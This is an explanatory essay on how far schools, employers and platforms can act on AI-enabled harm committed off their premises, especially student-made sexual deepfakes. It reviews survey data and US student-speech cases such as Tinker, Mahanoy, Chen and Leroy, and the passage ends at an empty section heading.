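# How far schools, employers and platforms can act on AI-enabled harm committed outside their walls

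## When an institution can act on harm done elsewhere

Institutional jurisdiction is an organisation's authority to investigate and sanction its own members. A school exercises it when it suspends a student, an employer when it dismisses an employee, and a platform when it closes an account. It is separate from a court's jurisdiction, and its limits were in dispute long before generative AI. AI has added a new kind of case. A student, employee or user can make a fake nude image or a cloned voice of someone in the same community with an AI tool that the institution neither supplies nor controls.

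Suppose a sixteen-year-old, at home on a Saturday, copies a classmate's photograph from her social media page. On his own phone, he uploads it to a nudification tool, an app or site that turns an ordinary picture of a person into a fake nude. The result is a sexual deepfake, an AI-made or AI-altered image or video that shows a real, identifiable person nude or in a sexual act without their consent. He sends it to four friends. By Monday much of the year group has seen it, and the girl stays at home.

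In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, ran clothed photographs of female classmates through a commercial nudification app, and the resulting images circulated in messaging groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents, points out that the girls never used the app, so safeguards that depend on who the user is could not protect them.

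In the Saturday case, the boy made the image in his bedroom or, strictly speaking, on a server that a company rents, perhaps abroad. He shared it over a messaging service, and the effect came to light at school. The making, the sharing and the effect are also spread across different places when an employee clones a colleague's voice on a Sunday, or when a streamer torments another streamer on a rival site. The head teacher, manager or moderator who hears of it has to work out whether any part of it is theirs to deal with.

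### Place, membership and effect

To act on harm done elsewhere, an institution needs a nexus, which is a link to the conduct strong enough to justify stepping in. The links usually considered are place, membership and effect.

An institution's plainest claim to authority is place, meaning that the harm happened on its premises, during its hours or on its equipment. The great advantage of this test is that everyone can see the boundary in advance. But it gives an odd result in the Saturday case, where the school would have authority over a second student who passes the picture round in the lunch queue on Monday but not over the boy who made it.

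One argument for acting on outside harm is that members agree to follow an institution's code of conduct wherever they are. This argument is strongest for platforms, because users accept the terms of service and can leave. It has some of the same force for employers, whose employees have signed a contract. It is weaker for public schools, because the law compels children to attend and they have agreed to very little. The argument also sets no limit on an institution's reach. Taken alone, it would let a school punish what a child says at the family table, where parents have a stronger claim to authority.

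One ground for acting is effect, meaning that the conduct has left someone at the institution unable to work or study. This ground fits sexual deepfakes best, and US law on student speech relies on it through the *Tinker* standard, which lets a public school restrict speech that materially disrupts its work. One objection is that disruption depends on how other people react, and a fair complaint about a coach can cause an uproar just as a cruel image can.

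Some cases also have no identifiable effect at school. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people for *Deepfake nudes and young people* (2025), and 2 percent of them, about two dozen, admitted to making deepfake nudes. Education Week (2025) reported that over half of this group had shared the images and 27 percent had not, though these percentages are rough because the group is so small. An image that never leaves its maker's phone is probably the hardest case for any institution to justify acting on, however much the person in it would object.

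A school can also do little when harm affects it but the person responsible is not its student. If the boy attends a different school, the girl's school has to deal with the effects but cannot suspend him. His own school could suspend him, but it may not have noticed any effects.

### The power to act and the duty to act

An institution's power to act is separate from its duty to act. People often confuse the two after an incident, when parents ask why the school "did nothing" and the school replies that the matter was outside its control. Both sides can be partly right. A school may lack the power to punish a student for something he did to a classmate over the weekend, yet still have a duty to her when she has to sit near him in class. It can meet much of that duty without punishing anyone, by stopping any image of her from spreading in the building, changing seating or timetables, telling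 her family, or reporting suspected abuse to the authorities. Conversely, a platform may have the right to close an account over something its owner did elsewhere, but no obligation to do so.

An important source of US schools' duty to act is Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, links sexual deepfakes to the harassment that Title IX covers, according to the trade outlet K-12 Dive. Employers have a comparable duty to deal with sexual harassment among their staff.

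The limits on an institution's power to act on harm done elsewhere depend heavily on whether it is public or private. The First Amendment restrains public schools and public employers, which are part of government, but not private schools, private companies or platforms. Private institutions act mainly under contract (an enrolment agreement, a job contract, terms of service) and under whatever statutes apply to them. Two students who do the same thing can therefore have different protections if one attends a public school and the other a private one. This difference matters in practice because reported cases since mid-2023 have involved both kinds of school, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI.

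Some state laws limit what private schools and employers can punish. California bars non-religious private high schools from disciplining students for speech that the First Amendment would protect off campus. Colorado prohibits most dismissals for lawful activity away from the workplace and outside working hours.

The constitutional limit probably matters less for the image itself than for the speech around it. Banerji (2026) notes in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* that several states have made it a crime to create and distribute such images. A student who sends one has a weak claim to constitutional protection. The claim is stronger for a student who makes a tasteless joke about the image, posts an obviously satirical fake of the principal, or publicly names the boy she thinks is responsible, but a school acting in haste may punish all of these students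 alike.

### What outside AI tools change

Making a realistic fake nude no longer takes technical skill. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which maps the technologies behind these images, describes the face-swap programs of the 2010s as requiring expertise and giving uneven results. Now anyone can upload a yearbook photo or a social media post and have a fake nude within minutes. Sergio Alexander, a researcher at Texas Christian University, likewise says in PBS's *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools* that people once needed some technical skill to make a realistic fake but now need only an app.

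Still images, at least, are also cheap to make. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, note that a popular open image model runs on 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. Video models need about 24 gigabytes, and a paid video clip costs roughly 17 times as much as an image. Student Privacy Compass (2025) warns school leaders in its toolkit that deepfakes are becoming easier to produce and harder to detect.

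Missing records may be the biggest change for an institution trying to establish who did what. In *Hand in Hand*, CDT's latest survey report (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), 89 percent of teachers said their school monitors students online. Of those teachers, 90 percent said the monitoring covers school-issued devices, 29 percent said it covers students' personal devices, and 39 percent said it runs outside school hours. Most schools therefore can't see what a boy does on his own phone over his family's connection. The operator of the tool he uses may hold a log, but a school can't easily get it, and a model that runs on a home computer leaves no log with any company. The school has to rely on screenshots, forwarded messages and what students say about each other, which are better evidence of who passed an image on than of who made it. Monitoring more personal devices could help,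 but the school would then be looking into every student's private life to catch a few.

AI leaves much of the problem unchanged. Cyberbullying already happened at home, at night, on personal phones, and classmates already spread it and brought it into school the next morning. In the CDT survey, 26 percent of students had heard of a genuine intimate image of someone at their school being shared without consent, compared with 12 percent for a sexual deepfake. The difference for the person depicted is that a deepfake can be made from an ordinary photograph, even if she has never taken an intimate picture or trusted anyone with one.

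### How common sexual deepfakes are among students

The surveys measure different things, and the wording matters.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laird and colleagues, June–August 2025 | 1,030 US students, grades 9–12 | Had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school being shared in 2024–25 | 12% (15% a year earlier) |
| Same | 806 teachers, grades 6–12 | Same | 8% (11%) |
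| Same | 1,018 parents, grades 6–12 | Same, for their child's school | 10% (7%) |
| Thorn, published March 2025 | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | Know someone who was a target | 1 in 8 |
| Same | Same | Were a target themselves | 1 in 17 |

The CDT question asks whether respondents have heard of deepfakes connected to their school. CDT (2024), the slide deck for the previous year's poll, gives the teachers' version, which asked about "deepfakes being shared that depict individuals associated with your school". Hundreds of students in a school of 1,500 can hear about a single image, while an image that nobody shared goes uncounted. The 12 percent therefore does not estimate how many students are victims. The fall from 15 percent is also uncertain. With roughly a thousand students in each year's sample, chance alone could move the difference by almost three points, and parents' awareness rose over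 the same period.

Thorn's survey measures victimisation more directly, but its figures are hard to reconcile. If one young person in seventeen has been a target, most teenagers should know at least one, yet only about one respondent in eight reports knowing one, and about one in ten among those aged 13 to 17. Perhaps targets tell almost nobody, or cases are concentrated in a few schools. Some respondents may also have interpreted the question loosely.

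Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse images to the US national tipline rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 440,000 in the first half of 2025, according to PBS. These reports cover every kind of offender, so we can learn little about students from them.

Cui, Wu and Zhang collected 3,661 threads from 4chan's *Adult Requests* board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Users of this board post photographs and ask strangers to turn them into sexual images. The researchers used software to sort the files and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people. By their count, 55.8 percent of these depicted non-celebrities, as did 60.3 percent of the videos alone. Requests for non-celebrities outnumbered those for celebrities by nearly three to one.

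Cui and colleagues compare the 55.8 percent with 4.7 percent in earlier research and describe the difference as a shift towards people in users' own social circles. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because the earlier figure comes from other sites, and one of the best studied, MrDeepFakes, allowed only celebrity targets. The classifier that separated celebrities from everyone else was right on 88 of 100 test images. If errors at that rate mostly labelled celebrities as non-celebrities, the true share of non-celebrities could be below half. The non-celebrity category also includes anyone without a large public following, not just classmates. The imbalance in requests is better evidence that plenty of people want such images of private individuals.

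The board also makes it harder to say who the culprit is. A student can get a sexual deepfake of a classmate by posting her photograph there and asking a stranger to make it. The stranger may be one of the small group of prolific producers, the busiest of whom made 780 items. The school has authority over the student but not over the stranger.

### How ready schools are

*Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, November 2026) reports new survey data from the EdWeek Research Center, the polling arm of the newspaper *Education Week*, showing that many educators are not well versed in the risk of deepfakes. In the CDT survey of summer 2025, 21 percent of teachers said their school or district had shared policies and procedures with teachers on handling sexual deepfakes, 69 percent said it had not and 10 percent were not sure. Some districts may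 have a policy that they never circulated, but a student looking for help is in much the same position either way. Only 10 percent of teachers had learned in training whom to tell about such an image, and only 11 percent of students said their school had given them this information.

Some schools have begun to address deepfakes in their written rules. A 2025 Illinois law directs schools to cover them in their cyberbullying policies. Daniel Krause, principal of Willowbrook High School in Villa Park, told Banerji that his district had added a definition and the legal consequences, partly to head off arguments that the existing rules did not apply. Defining the offence does not settle whether a school can act on what a student does at home.

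When schools respond, they seem to respond severely. Of the 37 teachers who knew that a student had shared a sexual deepfake and knew what followed, 59 percent reported a suspension of three days or more, an expulsion or a referral to the police. The sample is small, and Laird and colleagues urge caution with the figure. Students appear to expect severe penalties to work. Eighty percent thought criminal penalties would be effective at preventing classmates from sharing these images, and 77 percent said the same of expulsion, but only 45 percent said so of a suspension of a day or two.

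Their answers are guesses about deterrence, the prevention of misconduct by the prospect of punishment. Deterrence depends on the certainty of a sanction (how likely it is), its severity, and its speed (how soon it follows the act). It works through how the boy with the phone sees these on Saturday night, which may have little to do with the rules in the handbook. A school can raise severity by rewriting a rule. Certainty is harder to raise because the school first has to find out who made the image, and speed is limited by the time a fair investigation takes.

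## Mahanoy v. B.L. and the test for off-campus student speech

Two Supreme Court decisions, made 52 years apart, mostly determine whether an American public school may punish the boy in the Saturday case. One concerned black armbands that students wore to school to protest the Vietnam War, and the other a cheerleader's profane post from a convenience store. Neither involved a student who had harmed a classmate, so courts deciding a case about a fake nude have to reason from fairly different facts.

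### Tinker and its two limbs

In December 1965 a group of adults and students in Des Moines, Iowa, agreed to wear black armbands over the holidays in support of a truce in Vietnam. The city's principals heard of the plan and decided to suspend any student who refused to take the armband off. Mary Beth Tinker, 13, her brother John, 15, and Christopher Eckhardt, 16, wore armbands to school. Their schools sent them home, and they sued.

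The Supreme Court sided with the students in *Tinker v. Des Moines Independent Community School District* (1969), holding that students keep their right to free speech at school and that officials need evidence before they restrict it. Des Moines had very little evidence. Only a few of the district's 18,000 students had worn armbands, and there had been some hostile remarks outside class but no threats or violence. The schools had also allowed campaign buttons and even the Iron Cross, so the ban singled out one opinion.

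Under the standard the Court set, a school may restrict expression that "materially disrupts classwork or involves substantial disorder or invasion of the rights of ...". Officials may act before a disruption happens if they can reasonably forecast it, but a general fear of trouble is not enough.

The standard's substantial-disruption limb protects the work of the school, while its rights-of-others limb protects the students targeted by the speech, whose right "to be secure and to be let alone" the Court mentioned only briefly. A sexual deepfake seems to fit the rights-of-others limb better, because lessons can carry on as usual while the girl depicted cannot face coming to school. Courts have mostly used the disruption limb, and FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, describes disruption as the main test and invasion of rights as the less-relied-upon one.

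*Tinker* also left some doubt about where the standard applies. The justices referred to conduct "in class or out of it", but the places they named were the cafeteria, the playing field and the campus during authorised hours. The Court later let schools restrict lewd speech at an assembly, articles in a school-sponsored newspaper and a banner promoting drugs at a school event. All of that speech took place at school or under school supervision.

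### A weekend post and a year's suspension

In 2017 Brandi Levy, whom the court papers call B.L., failed to make the varsity cheerleading squad at her public high school in Mahanoy City, Pennsylvania. The coaches offered her another year on the junior varsity squad and gave a varsity place to an incoming freshman. That Saturday, at a shop called the Cocoa Hut, she posted a photograph of herself and a friend with their middle fingers raised, captioned "Fuck school fuck softball fuck cheer fuck everything." She complained about the freshman's selection in a second post.

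About 250 Snapchat friends could see the posts for 24 hours. At least one of them photographed the screen and shared the pictures, and a student showed them to her mother, one of the squad's coaches. Several students went to the coaches "visibly upset". The coaches suspended B.L. from the junior varsity squad for a year, and the school board upheld the decision even though she had apologised.

A federal district court found that the posts had not substantially disrupted the school. It ordered the school to put her back on the squad and clear her record. The school district appealed.

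### The Third Circuit's boundary

The case was appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania. In *B.L. v. Mahanoy Area School District* (2020), two of the three judges on the panel went much further than the district court and held that *Tinker* does not apply to any off-campus speech. They counted speech as off campus if it took place outside channels that the school owns, operates or supervises and nobody would reasonably take it for the school's own.

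Other appeals courts had let schools regulate more off-campus speech. Some applied *Tinker* whenever a student could reasonably foresee that a post would reach the school. Others applied it when the post had a sufficient nexus to the school's educational interests. Judge Krause, writing for the majority, argued that courts had developed both tests in hard cases and then applied them to easy ones. The foreseeability test began in a case about a student who sent friends a drawing of his teacher being shot, and a court later used it against a student who had urged people to contact an official about a postponed concert.

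Krause objected to foreseeability because almost anything a student posts online will now reach somebody at school. Her example was a weekend blog post naming every teacher the writer thinks incompetent. Classmates will certainly discuss it at lunch, but in her view posting it is still different from standing up in class and saying it. She found the nexus test circular because a court using it decides whether *Tinker* applies by asking whether the speech interferes with the school, which is what *Tinker* is supposed to test once it applies.

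The district also argued that B.L. had given up her right to post when she accepted the team's rules. This is the membership argument for institutional jurisdiction, and it failed because the rules, as worded, did not cover her post. One rule covered behaviour at games and other events, another banned negative "information" but not opinions, and a third applied only during the sports season. The judges avoided deciding whether a public school could ever require students to give up such a right as a condition of joining a team. They did hold that the mildness of a penalty makes no constitutional difference, so the First Amendment applies to removing a student from a team just as it does to suspending her from class.

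The ruling had two limits. The judges wrote that a student who opens his phone at school and shows a classmate last night's post is speaking on campus, and that *Tinker* applies to him. They also reserved judgment on off-campus speech that threatens violence or harasses particular students or teachers. In the Saturday case, the school could therefore have used *Tinker* against the student who passed the image round in the lunch queue, but its power over the boy who made the image would have remained undecided.

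Judge Ambro agreed that B.L. should win but thought his colleagues did not need to make a new rule, because her post had not disrupted anything. He worried about harder cases, such as one where a student posts a mocking re-enactment of police violence and the post causes uproar at school. In 2025 the Second Circuit decided an appeal with similar facts.

### Why the Supreme Court rejected the boundary

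Eight justices ruled for B.L. in the Supreme Court's *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021). Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion nevertheless rejected the Third Circuit's reasoning. A school's special interests do not always disappear when a student leaves campus, he wrote, and he listed behaviour that "may call for school regulation" there:

- serious or severe bullying or harassment that targets particular individuals;
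- threats aimed at teachers or other students;
- breaches of rules about lessons, written work, computers or online school activities;
- breaches of school security devices, including material held in school computers.

Even B.L.'s lawyers accepted that schools could regulate some speech beyond the physical campus. They would have treated speech on the way to and from school, in remote lessons or on a school laptop as on-campus speech. The Court was unsure how long such a list of exceptions should be and whether it should vary with a student's age. With so much teaching now done by computer, the justices declined to define "off campus".

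Severe harassment of a named classmate comes first on Breyer's list, and a fake nude of her sent round her year group is as clear an example as any. But schools should not rely too heavily on the list. Breyer took it from the briefs and did not need it to decide the case, since B.L. had harassed nobody. He also did not say what a school must prove once behaviour falls within it. FindLaw states in its summary that schools can regulate off-campus speech if it substantially disrupts the school, which is firmer than what the Court said, because Breyer expressly refused to set a general test.

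### What weakens a school's claim

Breyer did name three features of off-campus speech that usually leave a school with less room to act.

The doctrine of *in loco parentis* puts a school in the parents' place when they cannot protect, guide or discipline the child themselves. Breyer thought this would rarely be so off campus, where parents are normally responsible for the child. This is easy to accept in B.L.'s case, since her parents could deal with her language if they wanted to. It is harder to accept when one student harms another from home. The offender's parents can discipline him, but the victim's parents cannot, and they may have no way to protect her from what his friends bring into school. The doctrine as Breyer described it concerns the speaker's parents and leaves the position of the victim's parents unclear.

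A school that regulates speech both on and off campus can control everything a student says in 24 hours. A student who is banned from swearing in class can still swear in the evening, unless the ban also applies off campus. Breyer wrote that courts must therefore be more sceptical of off-campus rules, and that a school has a "heavy burden" if it wants to restrict political or religious speech outside its own programme. This argument gives little help to the boy in the Saturday case, because people need somewhere to complain about their school but have no similar need to circulate a fake nude of a classmate.

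Breyer thought schools had their own reason to protect unpopular opinions, because schools are "the nurseries of democracy" and popular ideas need less protection. A student's post accusing the school of covering up a deepfake scandal may be speech he wanted schools to defend, even if it infuriates the head teacher.

Justice Breyer concluded that these features together reduce the leeway schools have under the First Amendment to regulate off-campus speech. He left it to later cases to decide when a speaker's off-campus location would be decisive.

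### How the Court judged the post

After refusing to write a general test, Breyer worked through B.L.'s post as an example, starting with what she had said. Apart from the swearing, the post criticized a team, its coaches and a school, and B.L. belonged to that community. It was not legally obscene, and it did not amount to fighting words, the face-to-face insults that the First Amendment does not protect. An adult who said the same thing would have had strong protection.

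*Supreme Court Protects Students' "Political or Religious Speech" Outside School* (2021), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reads *Mahanoy* as defining political speech broadly enough to include vulgar criticism of school programmes and officials. On that reading, a crude AI parody of a principal may also count as political speech.

Breyer then noted that B.L. had posted outside school hours, away from school, on her own phone and to a private circle of friends. She had not named the school or aimed abuse at anyone in the school community.

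He weighed this against the school's interests. The school's interest in teaching good manners was weak because the student was in her parents' care and the school had shown no general effort to stop students swearing outside class. Its evidence of disruption was also weak. Students had talked about the posts for five to ten minutes of an algebra class over a couple of days, and a coach who was asked whether she expected any other disruption said no. There was little sign that team morale had seriously suffered. A coach had testified that the school acted because "negativity" was "out there", but the Court had held in *Tinker* that such a general fear could not justify a punishment.

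Several of the same facts would favor the boy who made the deepfake. He also acted on a weekend, at home and on his own phone, and he sent the image to four friends, far fewer than B.L.'s 250. A court that only counted these features might find for him. But B.L. attacked an institution, whereas he used a real girl's face and body, and the school would be trying to protect her rather than teach him manners. Whether it could also prove substantial disruption would depend on what happened at school on Monday.

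### Alito on consent and Thomas on history

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the majority but asked why attending a public school should reduce a student's free speech at all. In his concurrence, reproduced by FindLaw, he answered that parents who enrol a child consent to give the school as much authority as it needs to do its job. Nearly 90 percent of American students attend public schools, but their parents sign no contract, so courts have to infer what the parents agreed to.

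On this view, parents accept that the school will regulate homework, online lessons, trips and perhaps abuse on the walk to school. They almost never give it power over a student's remarks on politics, religion or social relations that are not aimed at the school or its members. If other students riot over such remarks, the school should punish the rioters. Alito placed threats, criticism of staff and hurtful remarks about other students between these extremes. He called the last "perhaps the most difficult category", because bullying and severe harassment are hard to define precisely enough for a rule about speech.

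Alito's approach explains where a school's power comes from and gives sensible answers in cases at either extreme, but it helps less with those in between. The boy's parents may say they never agreed to let the school discipline him for what he did in his bedroom, while the girl's parents probably expected the school to act if a classmate did this to her. Both families enrolled a child under the same terms, so a judge who infers consent has to decide whose expectation was reasonable, and that is much the same question as whether the school should have the power.

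A Pennsylvania high school had once used the laptops it issued to read students' private messages and photograph them in their homes. Alito did not read the Court's decision as approving of that, or as applying to students at public universities, who are older and often live away from their parents.

Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, would have upheld the suspension. He argued that when the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868, schools could punish off-campus speech that had a "direct and immediate tendency" to harm the school. His leading example was *Lander v. Seaver*, an 1859 Vermont case. An 11-year-old boy driving his father's cow past his teacher's house called him "Old Jack Seaver" in front of other pupils, and the teacher whipped him the next day. The Vermont Supreme Court thought the teacher had authority to punish the remark because of its effect on the school.

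Alito replied that researchers had found only this one case from before 1868 about a public school and a student's off-premises speech, and that nobody in it seems to have raised the state's free-speech clause. One case is weak evidence of how people in 1868 understood the right, although Thomas also cited later cases, treatises and school manuals that followed it. Thomas's test would give a school clear power over the boy with the deepfake, but also over a child who calls a teacher old.

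Thomas's practical criticism is harder to dismiss. He wrote that the majority had assumed B.L. spoke off campus without considering how to locate a post that people can read in several places. Someone who makes vulgar flyers at home and hands them out at school has brought them onto campus, and Thomas thought the same might be true of some social media posts. He argued that schools may often have more authority over such posts than over in-person conversations off campus, because posts spread quickly and students can open them in class. He still treated B.L.'s post as off campus, since there was little evidence that anyone had received it at school and the coach had seen only a copy.

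Justice Thomas predicted that courts and schools would "almost certainly be at a loss" to know what *Mahanoy* meant. In *L. M. v. Middleborough* (2025), which the Supreme Court declined to hear, he repeated that *Tinker* has no basis in the Constitution but accepted that lower courts must follow it until the justices revisit it.

### What the ruling left open

The Court did not define "off campus". A school's case is strongest when it can show that a student displayed or forwarded the image on its premises. Its authority is less clear if a student sends the image from home on Saturday and a friend first opens it during Monday's maths lesson, because the sender did nothing at school and may not have meant anyone to bring the image there.

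The Court also left "serious or severe" undefined. Before generative AI, the Fourth Circuit had upheld the suspension of a student who set up an online group accusing a classmate of having a sexually transmitted disease, reasoning that harassment can leave victims depressed and afraid to go to school. Breyer neither approved nor rejected that decision. A judge might look for a campaign lasting weeks, and a single deepfake could then fall short. Or a judge might find one image severe enough if it is sexual, realistic and impossible to take back. The second reading seems better because the harm comes from what the picture shows and how widely it spreads. Schools need an answer because Title IX can require them to respond to harassment.

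For sexual deepfakes, the most important open question may be whether a school can punish speech that invades another student's rights but causes no substantial disruption. *Tinker* joins the two grounds with "or". In *Mahanoy*, the Supreme Court likewise looked for evidence of substantial disruption or "threatened harm to the rights of others", and it mentioned protecting members of the school community separately from preventing disruption. This wording suggests that either ground can suffice. But neither decision upheld a punishment on the rights-of-others ground or explained which rights it covers.

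*Put Mahanoy Where Your Mouth Is*, an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, describes the "invasion of the rights of others" limb as relatively underexplored and suggests that it could become schools' main justification for stepping in online. That is risky, because almost any unkind remark could be said to invade somebody's rights. In *Invasion of the rights of others and student speech* (2025), David Hudson, a law professor at Belmont University, wants courts to get the limb right so that schools can deal with real harm without infringing their students' free speech. Courts could keep the limb narrow by requiring a right that the law already recognises outside school. Sexual deepfakes would often meet that requirement, given the state criminal laws against them, but hurt feelings alone would not.

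Education Week's *Supreme Court Rejects Appeal Over School's Ban of 'Let's Go Brandon' Sweatshirts* (2026) covers a student speech case that the Court declined to hear in October 2026, and *Middleborough* was another. Both concerned clothes worn at school, so neither would have been a natural case for settling what schools can do about speech at home. Lower courts have had to decide that themselves, and they will find it hardest when the school day goes on as normal. If the boy's four friends keep the picture to themselves and the girl learns of it in the summer holidays, her school will struggle to show any disruption, and its power to punish him may depend on a phrase that the Supreme Court has barely explained.

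## Chen and Leroy, two appeals that show where the line falls

Two federal appeals courts have applied *Mahanoy* to off-campus posts that upset other students far more than B.L.'s did. In *Chen v. Albany School District* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, let a school punish two students over a private Instagram account. In *Leroy v. Livingston Manor Central School District* (2025), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled for a student whose Snapchat post had led to a protest at his school. Whom the posts were about explains the different results much better than audience size does, since the school won in *Chen* even though the account had only about 13 followers.

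### The private account in Albany

In November 2016 Cedric Epple, a student at Albany High School in California, set up a second Instagram account for jokes he did not want most people to see. He let in only close friends and turned down several requests to follow it. Over the next four months he posted insults about students at the school. Some were about braces, glasses or weight, and others were racist and violent. He drew nooses around the necks of a Black basketball player and her coach, and put a picture of a Black classmate next to one of a gorilla. After an argument with another Black student, he wrote that he was close to bringing his rope to school.

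Kevin Chen, one of the followers, did much less. He praised the gorilla post, swore at a follower who objected to it and "liked" a post that used a racial slur for a classmate. He also photographed a Black student in class without her permission, and Epple posted the picture.

The posts reached the school through the account's followers. One follower showed several posts to the basketball player over a weekend in March 2017. The following Monday, a student borrowed another follower's phone, saying she had to call her mother, and took it to the toilets, where she and a friend photographed the account. About ten students gathered, some crying or yelling, and were too upset to go to their next class. Teachers had to drop their lesson plans because so many students wanted to talk about it. Several targeted students said their grades fell, and one missed days of school before her parents withdrew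 her.

The school suspended both boys for five days, then extended the suspensions while it tried to expel them. The school board expelled Epple, but a federal judge blocked Chen's expulsion hearing.

Judge Daniel Collins, writing for the Ninth Circuit, first asked whether the school could have punished the same posts on campus. If students had handed them out as flyers, he wrote, they would obviously have conflicted with the targeted students' right to be let alone. He was relying on the part of *Tinker* that protects the rights of other students. He also drew on an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling that sexual harassment threatens a student's sense of physical and psychological security because it treats her as a sexual object, and he thought racial abuse did similar damage. That earlier ruling may be the most useful precedent for a school dealing with a fake nude.

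Collins then asked whether it mattered that the boys had posted off campus. The Ninth Circuit's nexus test weighs the harm to the school, whether the speech would foreseeably reach and affect it, and how closely the speech's content and context relate to it. The Third Circuit had called such tests circular, but Collins found nothing in *Mahanoy* that ruled out the Ninth Circuit's. Epple had meant the account to stay private. Collins did not think that decided the matter, reasoning that Epple had in effect built a "ticking bomb" because any follower could copy a post or show it to someone.

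Epple also complained of a heckler's veto, in which an audience silences a speaker by reacting badly enough. Collins answered that these posts were severe harassment of particular students, and that a school acting in the parents' place has to protect children from their classmates. That reasoning gives some weight to the position of the victim's parents, whereas *Mahanoy* had discussed only the speaker's. Epple had himself described the posts as jokes for his friends, which made it hard to argue that the school was suppressing an opinion.

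Collins compared Chen to a student who eggs on a bully. Several of the targets had said the abuse felt worse because they knew other students had joined in. But the school could not punish every follower. As Education Week reported, the trial judge had thrown out the suspensions of students who had only followed the account, read it or commented on posts that targeted nobody in particular. The appeal left that part of his decision in place.

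### Seven minutes on Snapchat

On 19 April 2021 a jury began deliberating in the trial of Derek Chauvin, the Minnesota police officer who killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck. That day Case Leroy, a high school senior in Livingston Manor, New York, lay on the ground by a car outside a dance studio. One friend knelt on Leroy's neck and gave a thumbs-up, and another took a picture. Leroy posted the picture to his Snapchat friends, many of them from his school, with the caption "Cops got another."

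He later testified that he had only been looking under the car for the source of a noise and had not noticed the resemblance. Angry messages arrived within minutes, and he took the post down after about seven. He also asked the friend who had knelt on him to remove his own version.

By then another student had taken a screenshot and reposted it on Facebook. Someone else circulated it with the school's contact details, and officials received 23 emails. The next day, teachers discussed the pictures in class, police stayed on the grounds and the school held an assembly of 15 to 20 minutes. Some students then knelt for nine minutes in protest.

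The superintendent kept Leroy out of school for nearly three weeks. He also barred him from sports, the class trip, the prom and graduation, although a state court later let him attend graduation. A federal trial judge upheld the punishment because the post had substantially disrupted the school.

Judge Barrington Parker, writing for the Second Circuit, reversed that decision. He analyzed the post much as Breyer had analyzed B.L.'s. Leroy's post contained no threat and was not obscene, he had posted it after school on his own phone, and it named neither the school nor anyone there. Parker thought it had even less to do with school than B.L.'s post, which had complained about cheerleading. The district had a real interest in teaching students about racism, but it had already done so through class discussions and an assembly, without restricting anyone's speech.

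### Why the listeners' anger did not decide it

The reaction in Livingston Manor was bigger than the few minutes of algebra lost in *Mahanoy*, but Parker still thought it too small to justify punishing speech that was only indirectly connected to the school. He also objected to counting all of it against Leroy, because much of it came from other people's decisions. Parents wrote in, students demonstrated and the district itself called the assembly. Parker reasoned that if a speaker's rights depended solely on how angry his listeners became, schools could suppress any unpopular view and could expand their own power by responding more dramatically.

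He took seriously the students who had written that they felt unsafe. He treated their safety as an interest separate from lost class time, one that might justify punishment even without an immediate disturbance in school. He therefore had to distinguish speech that threatens students' sense of security from speech that deeply offends them. He wrote that schools may not punish off-campus speech for being offensive, but may sometimes punish threatening speech there even when it falls short of a "true threat", the legal term for a serious expression of intent to commit violence.

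Parker classed Leroy's post as merely offensive for two reasons. In its documents, the district wrote of teaching him a lesson and deterring "similarly insensitive conduct", but not of protecting anyone. Leroy had also removed the post as soon as he saw how people were taking it, which suggested that he had not meant to threaten, bully or harass.

In 2022 the Tenth Circuit ruled on a similar post from Colorado. Colorado Lawyer's *C1.G. v. Siegfried* (2022) describes a student who photographed friends in wigs and hats at a thrift store and captioned the picture with a joke about exterminating Jews. He deleted it within hours and apologised. His school expelled him for a year, but the appeals court revived his lawsuit, according to Education Week's *Appeals Court Revives Student's Free Speech Suit Over Antisemitic Social Media Post* (2022). In both cases the joke was about a group of people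 or a public event and did not target a particular classmate.

Parker's argument about listeners is persuasive for posts like these, but less so for harassment, because the harm there is largely the target's reaction. The Albany students who missed class were also reacting, but many of them were the people in the pictures.

### Judge Pérez on fear and recklessness

Judge Myrna Pérez agreed that Leroy should win but thought it was a close case. In her concurrence, she criticized the majority for not explaining to schools how to tell speech that causes fear from speech that causes offence. She argued that threats, bullying and harassment belong together because they all make students afraid and so less able to learn. Most children cannot choose whether to go to school or whom they sit beside, so the school has to be able to protect them.

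Under her test, a court would first ask whether a student could reasonably see the speech as threatening, bullying or harassing in context, and whether it disrupted that student's learning or the school had good reason to expect it would. A teacher who saw the student in class the next day could give useful evidence. Naming a target would help the school's case, but Pérez did not require it, because abuse aimed at a vulnerable group can frighten its members too.

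The court would then have to find that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously ignored a substantial risk of that effect. Pérez borrowed this standard from *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), where the Supreme Court required recklessness before a state could punish someone for a true threat. The standard would protect a student who makes a bad mistake, or whose words someone else distorts. But she wrote that a student who knowingly runs the risk "can hardly complain" of being punished for other people's reactions.

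Leroy won under this test because he had tried to undo the harm and because the district had found only that he should have known better. The majority declined to adopt her recklessness requirement, so it is not binding.

*Chen* might have been harder to decide if it had depended on Epple's intent. He tried to keep his targets from seeing the account, which could show either that he wanted to avoid harm or that he understood the danger and went ahead anyway. Collins did not have to choose between these readings, because he asked what was foreseeable, not what Epple intended. A student who privately shares a sexual deepfake is likely to make the same defence, that he never meant the person depicted to find out.

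### Memes of a principal and an insult about a peer

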